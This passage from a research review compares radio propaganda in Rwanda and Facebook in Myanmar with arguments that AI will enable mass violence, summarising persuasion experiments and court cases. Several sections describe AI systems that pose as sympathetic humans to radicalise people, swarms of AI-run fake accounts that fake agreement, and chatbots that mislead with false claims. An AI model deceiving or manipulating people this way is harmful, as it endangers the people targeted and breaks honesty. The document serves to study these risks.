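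Amnesty drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to one document, more than 70 percent of the views of a video of Wirathu came from Facebook's automatic suggestions of what to watch next. This is direct evidence of amplification, but it dates from after the company banned Wirathu in 2018. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64 percent of all decisions to join extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools, but the underlying research was about Germany. It is reasonable to infer that similar software was spreading hatred in Myanmar before August 2017. It is not known how much of the hatred people saw was due to this software, or how many of them then acted on it.

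### Comparing places with and without access

Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, took an approach much like Yanagizawa-Drott's. Most people in Myanmar went online by mobile phone, mainly through the Facebook app, so Tähtinen used differences in mobile coverage between places as a proxy for access to Facebook. Despite the hate campaign, access was not associated with a higher probability or intensity of conflict overall. During the Rohingya crisis, places with access did have a slightly higher probability of conflict, but Tähtinen calls the evidence only suggestive.

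A draft from three years earlier, Tähtinen (2021), reported that access to Facebook reduced conflict on average, but that inflammatory posts might escalate it where ethnic tensions were particularly high. The draft used a sudden change in Facebook's availability and local differences in coverage. The published version no longer reports an average reduction, and it confines the possible harm to the Rohingya crisis. Both versions point to harm where Straus's idea of a conditional media effect would predict it. But because the main result changed so much between versions, it is a weak basis for either blaming Facebook or clearing it.

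The method would also miss the most likely ways Facebook could have contributed to the violence of 2017. Soldiers led the attacks, and many belonged to two light infantry divisions that the army had moved into Rakhine that August. If Facebook had hardened these men, it had done so at bases far away, and researchers could not detect that effect from phone coverage in the villages the soldiers burned. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott could at least look for spillover within 10 kilometres.

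Facebook could also have influenced national opinion. Many people in Myanmar supported the army's campaign, and their support may have made the generals more confident that they could expel the Rohingya without domestic opposition. As in Rwanda, comparing places cannot detect an effect that operates through decisions in the capital. The comparison could also overstate Facebook's effect, because people with phones can report attacks that would otherwise go unrecorded. Better reporting might explain some of the slight link around the Rohingya crisis.

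Surveys give another reason for caution. *Social media alone isn't making us more intolerant*, published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, reports that Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people who were offline. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that simply using the site made people hateful. It does not show that Facebook made anyone more tolerant, since the people who got online first were probably younger, more urban and better educated.

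### How far the parallel with RTLM holds

The comparison with Rwanda began in May 2015 with a talk at Facebook's headquarters by David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city. He later told Reuters he had warned in it that the platform risked playing the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

At the ICJ hearings in January 2026, a speaker quoted in Maryknoll Magazine's *International Court* (2026) listed "accusations in a mirror" among the Tatmadaw's propaganda themes, alongside dehumanisation and threats to racial purity. The term means accusing one's victims of planning what one intends to do to them, and it comes from a propaganda manual that researchers found in Rwanda after the genocide. The two campaigns were similar in content, but the parallel is weaker for the media that carried it.

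The military's network of Facebook pages is a better match for RTLM than the company itself. RTLM's managers and presenters wanted people to hear its message, whereas nobody has shown that anyone at Facebook wanted the Rohingya harmed. Facebook was more like a transmitter owner who rents to anyone, ignores complaints about one customer and gives a stronger signal to whatever draws a crowd.

The Rwandan state also had more control over its medium. After hardliners seized power in April 1994, the same political camp ran the government, the militias and the station. Myanmar's rulers could cut people off from Facebook, as they did in Mandalay, and in 2019 they shut down the internet in ten townships in Rakhine and neighbouring Chin State. But they could not decide how the site ranked posts, and the company could ban the head of the army, whereas Rwanda's information minister had failed even to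 restrain RTLM. IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control?* summarises research on Myanmar after the 2021 coup, which found that the internet can aid either liberalisation or oppression, depending on how well the government can monitor and influence the network.

The difference between a broadcast and a ranked feed matters most for explaining how media cause killing. RTLM's listeners heard the same words at the same moment, which could help them coordinate an attack, whereas Facebook users each saw a different selection of posts at different times. Counts of likes and shares can show users that many others approve, but a feed is better suited to changing attitudes over years than to gathering a crowd on a particular morning. Because the army could give orders, it did not need Facebook to gather anyone in August 2017.

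The best-supported finding about RTLM is that violence began sooner where people could receive it. This lends little support to the usual claim about Facebook, that it gradually made the public see the Rohingya as less than human. The quantitative research on Rwanda hardly tests that kind of influence. There are rival estimates of how many people took part in Rwanda because of the radio, but no comparable estimate for Myanmar.

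*Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (New Mandala, 2026) reports that hatred of the Rohingya is surging online in the Southeast Asian countries where many of them live as refugees, while social media companies have cut back on moderation. None of those countries' armies is waging a campaign like the one in Rakhine. If Straus is right about conditional effects, the posts could still lead to harassment and local attacks, but not to killing on the scale of 2017.

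### The court cases

In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It also asked an American court to make Facebook hand over material the company had deleted. In September 2021 a magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, ordered Facebook to hand it over, writing that the company had rightly removed "content that fueled a genocide" but had made a mistake by not sharing it. A district judge reversed that order in December. Evidence about Facebook still reached the ICJ, because the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) gave both sides an analysis of anti-Rohingya hate speech on the site, one of nine reports listed on the IIMM's page *ICJ*.

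On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court examined what it called the "Facebook military network" and treated hate speech as one of the factors from which it inferred genocidal intent. The German journalist Björn Staschen (2026) quotes its finding that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya" through this network. DeHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, quotes the judges' finding that the state had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat". The judges wrote that this contributed to a climate in which a group could become a target for destruction.

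Yet the judges also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Johnson (2026) reports in *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* that The Gambia's lawyers had said a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence in a video posted on Facebook in August 2017. In the Media Case, by contrast, the appeal judges upheld the finding that some RTLM broadcasts were incitement.

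The ICJ's decision on incitement does not mean that the posts had no effect, because incitement is a crime whatever its results. The use of hate speech to infer intent also does not show that the posts caused killings, because propaganda can reveal what a general plans to do even if it persuades nobody.

The judgment concerns state responsibility. *'Fuelling hatred': Myanmar genocide ruling spotlights general turned president* (AFP, 2026) explains that it repeatedly names Min Aung Hlaing, now Myanmar's president, but does not rule on individual guilt. PBS News pointed out in *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026) that the ICJ cannot enforce its orders, which include reparations to the Rohingya. The court also has no jurisdiction over companies, so the ruling does not decide whether Meta is liable.

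Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021, seeking more than $150 billion. Their main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Two women argue that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages, which would make the company responsible for its own design as well as for users' posts. A panel of the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled against them, and they asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request, arguing that the circuit's interpretation of Section 230 did not need revisiting, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. If the panel's ruling stands, the women will not get a jury trial on the evidence of amplification.

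## The precedent in arguments about AI, 2020 to 2026

Writers on AI seldom cite RTLM. They more often point to Facebook in Myanmar, Nazi radio or the general lesson that propaganda prepares the way for atrocity, and argue that AI will make propaganda more persuasive or spread it further. Recent experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions and persuade people to sign petitions, but the experiments did not test whether chatbots can lead people to commit violence.

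### Who draws the comparison

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, linked Rwanda to AI in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly on the Thirty-Second Commemoration* (2026). He recalled that propaganda "flooded the airwaves" before the genocide, then warned that digital platforms now spread incitement faster and farther, "fuelled by artificial intelligence and misguided algorithms". He had made a similar point about digital technologies in general in a message published by the United Nations (2025). He was giving warnings at a memorial and did not estimate the radio's effect, so his statement that words "paved the way" for atrocity could be true whether RTLM was responsible for 1 percent of participation or 30 percent.

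Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, told the magazine Rest of World that Facebook posts about the conflict in Ethiopia were "reminiscent of what was seen on Radio Mille Collines", according to The JFA's *Facebook's hate-speech-promoting algorithm has led to genocide once*. Gebru was comparing the content of the posts with what RTLM's presenters had said. The only AI involved was the software that ranked the posts.

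The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls social media algorithms "fundamentally different from printing presses and radio sets" in a passage from his book *Nexus*, reproduced in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*. A radio set plays whatever the station transmits, whereas Facebook's software chose which posts to recommend, so Harari compares the software to a newspaper editor. That is a fair description, but it weakens the contrast with Rwanda, because RTLM's managers and presenters also chose what people heard.

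*Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda made with generative AI, takes its historical example from Nazi Germany, where Joseph Goebbels commissioned a cheap "people's receiver" to bring broadcasts into homes. It argues that generative AI could remove one of the main limitations of computer-assisted propaganda.

### Two arguments

The argument from persuasion can be set out as follows:

1. Propaganda has moved some people to take part in mass violence.
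2. AI can persuade people better than earlier propagandists could, because it can hold a conversation with each of them.
3. People who want mass violence will be able to use such AI.
4. Therefore AI will move more people to violence.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the ways AI systems mislead people, describes a system that searches online behaviour for people who are open to radicalisation, poses as a sympathetic human, and feeds them increasingly violent ideas. Such a system would not need to turn an average person into a killer. If one person in 100,000 responded, a campaign that reached 50 million people would produce 500 recruits.

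The argument from amplification does not depend on AI being persuasive at all:

1. Mass violence becomes more likely when more people see hateful propaganda.
2. Ranking software shows people content that provokes a reaction, and hateful content often does.
3. Generative AI makes such content cheap to produce in any quantity.
4. Therefore AI will make mass violence more likely.

The research on RTLM is more relevant to this second argument. The programmes were the same everywhere, so the estimates measure the effect of more people being able to hear a message rather than the effect of a more convincing message.

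The weakest step in the amplification argument is the inference that producing more propaganda exposes people to more of it. People have limited time to read and watch, so a large amount of new propaganda may mostly replace older propaganda.

### What chatbots have persuaded people to do

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

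Two of the findings bear on the fear of tailored radicalisation. Giving the model information about the person increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point, which suggests that personal targeting matters less than many people assume. However, extra training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. An armed group could therefore use a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's permission.

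Opinions about candidates moved less. In a study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, Kamala Harris supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Chatbots that argued for a person's preferred candidate had little effect. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a covert campaign could have a different effect (Nature Asia, 2025).

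AI is now also more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, some of whom were world champions. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

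Most of the change wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the American election study, reports that about a third of the effect remained in that study. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the debater study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a single conversation is a poor model of a radio station that broadcast every day for a year. People who talk to a chatbot daily might keep more of the change, but these experiments did not test that.

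These results are about opinions, whereas the dispute over RTLM is about whether it changed what people did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, came closer to testing this by asking people to sign real petitions and give money. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

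The ways of arguing that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was mainly among those who already did.

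That last result is the most worrying for atrocity prevention because it suggests that AI may be better at getting sympathisers to act than at creating hostility in people who feel none. Straus thought RTLM had similarly encouraged men who were already inclined to violence. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. Most of the perpetrators Straus surveyed joined after someone recruited them in person, and a chatbot cannot go to someone's home and threaten him.

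Researchers cannot ethically try to persuade people to kill. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) avoids this problem by using AI agents as the targets. Their support for violent protest fell at first whether or not another agent tried to persuade them, but after about ten turns it was slightly higher in the group exposed to persuasion than in the group that was not. This is evidence about how language models behave in long conversations, and it does not predict how humans would behave.

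### Audiences and governments

Radio propaganda has had very different effects on different audiences. The economist Maja Adena and colleagues found in 2015 that Nazi radio increased antisemitic acts where antisemitism was already strong, and backfired where it had been weak. In their review of research on media bias in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) similarly conclude that propaganda is generally better at reinforcing and radicalising existing attitudes than at creating new ones, although autocratic governments that monopolise the media may have an advantage.

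If this pattern holds for AI, the first argument also needs the premise that the audience is already hostile. A chatbot that spread ethnic hatred might have no effect or provoke a backlash in a country with little such hatred, but it would be more dangerous in a country like Rwanda in 1994.

Rwanda also provides evidence that radio can reduce hostility. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) examined the post-genocide government's broadcasts on Radio Rwanda, which promoted a shared national identity. Like Yanagizawa-Drott, Blouin and Mukand compared villages that received the signal with villages where hills blocked it. They adjusted for RTLM's earlier coverage and for genocide prosecutions, but sampled only 438 people in 52 villages.

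In one test, participants saw pictures of Hutu and Tutsi men, each paired with a neutral statement, and later had to recall who had said what. People who think in ethnic terms tend to confuse one Hutu with another Hutu, or one Tutsi with another Tutsi. In villages with reception, people were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to sort the men by ethnicity. They were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a cooperative task. In a private trust game played with money, they offered 47 percent more to members of the other group.

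Rwandans had reason to fake tolerance, because the government can jail people for "genocide ideology". In villages without reception, people did offer over 25 percent more in public than in private. In villages with reception, the two amounts were similar, which suggests that attitudes there had changed along with behaviour.

This result supports one part of the persuasion argument, because it shows that broadcasts can change how people see another ethnic group, even after a genocide. But the broadcasts ran for years alongside rewritten textbooks, compulsory community work and the threat of prison, so radio may have worked only as part of that programme. The direction of the change also depended on who controlled the station, and a government could likewise use persuasive AI for reconciliation as easily as for incitement.

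### Public broadcasts and private conversations

A broadcast can also help people act together without changing their opinions. Suppose 40 men are willing to join an attack, but each will go only if he expects at least 29 others to come. A chatbot that speaks to each man privately may convince all 40 that the attack is justified, but none will go because none knows about the others. If they all hear a call on the radio, each man knows that the others heard it and that they know he heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it can be enough to bring out the whole group.

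Human Rights Watch says Rwandan radio delivered its message "directly and simultaneously to a wide audience". Li writes that RTLM's broadcasts in many ways regulated the rhythm of the killing. The 2024 study's finding on onset also fits the common-knowledge explanation. Common knowledge also affects people who might resist, because they learn that their neighbours have heard the same threats.

Private messages can coordinate an attack if the sender has authority. A militia commander can tell each of his men when and where to meet, and they will believe that the others have the same orders. An anonymous chatbot can also tell each man that the others have the same orders, but he has less reason to believe it.

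The more obvious successors to RTLM are public channels on messaging platforms. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, likens them to radio, except that users can interact more and almost anyone can set up a channel. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *2023 Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention Background Paper* explains that social media users make the content themselves and respond to one another. Their reactions let followers see what others think of a post, which radio listeners could only guess.

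AI could fake those reactions. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms, large groups of AI agents that run many accounts and imitate how people behave in a community. They add that the eventual impact is "not predetermined". Unlike simple automated accounts that repeat a slogan, the agents in a swarm could remember earlier conversations, answer critics and appear to agree independently.

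Habimana's on-air conversation with a killer at a roadblock could have worked in a similar way, because it let listeners know that others had already started killing. An AI swarm could invent hundreds of such men, but they could not turn up, and people in a village can see whether their neighbours are gathering. The deception would work best if it brought out a few real attackers, whose presence would convince others. If nobody came, people would have less reason to believe the next call.

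### The sceptics and the reply to them

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool and that mass persuasion usually fails unless it tells them what they already want to hear. In 2023, Mercier, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay applied this reasoning to generative AI, arguing that misinformation was already plentiful and that demand, not supply, limits how much of it people consume, so producing more would make little difference.

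Some of the experimenters share these doubts about reach. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the debater study that exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each message, so exposure may matter more for mass influence. Their participants were paid to take part and talked for a median of 14 minutes, and a propagandist would struggle to get that much attention from strangers.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assessed 112 false or misleading items investigated by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, all of them possibly made or altered with AI. It judged that 66 had little or no potential for specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim and in a handful of others because believers lacked the means or motive to act on it. It judged that the other 46 had substantial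 potential for harm, which for some included unrest or vigilante violence. The study did not count how often harm occurred, and the fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 items.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a small average effect can still matter if it reaches organised armed groups. An average shift of two points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a great deal, and a few dozen militiamen can do more harm than thousands of civilians who only hold hostile opinions. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated a stronger effect for militias, which is consistent with this reply.

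The reply is right about averages, but experiments on political opinion cannot measure the danger of AI helping an armed group in ways other than persuasion. Members of such a group have already decided to fight, so they need persuading least. AI would add most by helping them choose when to act, find recruits or identify victims. RTLM helped identify victims when it broadcast names and number plates.

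### What researchers have observed in Mali and Ethiopia

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) examined two countries where armed conflict and online propaganda already overlap. As of October 2026, they had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale anywhere. They expect teams of people using AI to come first, because local operatives have the accounts, contacts and knowledge of what will convince an audience.

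They distinguish four levels of automation:

| Level | What the AI does | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted production | Writes, translates or varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Supplies many accounts with distinct identities | Direct most of the activity |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions | Supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate aims | Speculative, so unknown |

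The Ethiopian examples belong near the bottom of this scale. AI-generated images, videos, voices and music have promoted Ethiopia's ambition to gain access to the Red Sea, and former officials and pro-government accounts have helped spread them. The government had already organised a "media army" of paid activists and influencers, so AI would add to an existing human network. The Red Sea material is nationalist, but Schroeder and colleagues do not describe it as a call to attack an ethnic group. They also cite a 2024 report of an AI-assisted network that supported Rwanda's government on X.

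In Mali, the state, its armed opponents and foreign governments all compete online to define the conflict. About 68 percent of journalists in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves, which leaves fewer people to check rumours. Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali because they considered it a likely place for AI manipulation to do serious damage. Their account of swarms there is a scenario, and they do not try to measure whether AI has increased violence in either country.

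AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English. This makes convincing fake speakers harder to create, though a propagandist can hire a local speaker to correct the text. It also makes hate speech harder to detect automatically, as it was in Burmese.

Most people in the region would not see the posts directly. Only 36 percent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people who are online include journalists, politicians and religious leaders, whose posts supply material for radio talk shows. A claim that began with fake accounts could therefore reach villagers through a radio presenter they already trust.
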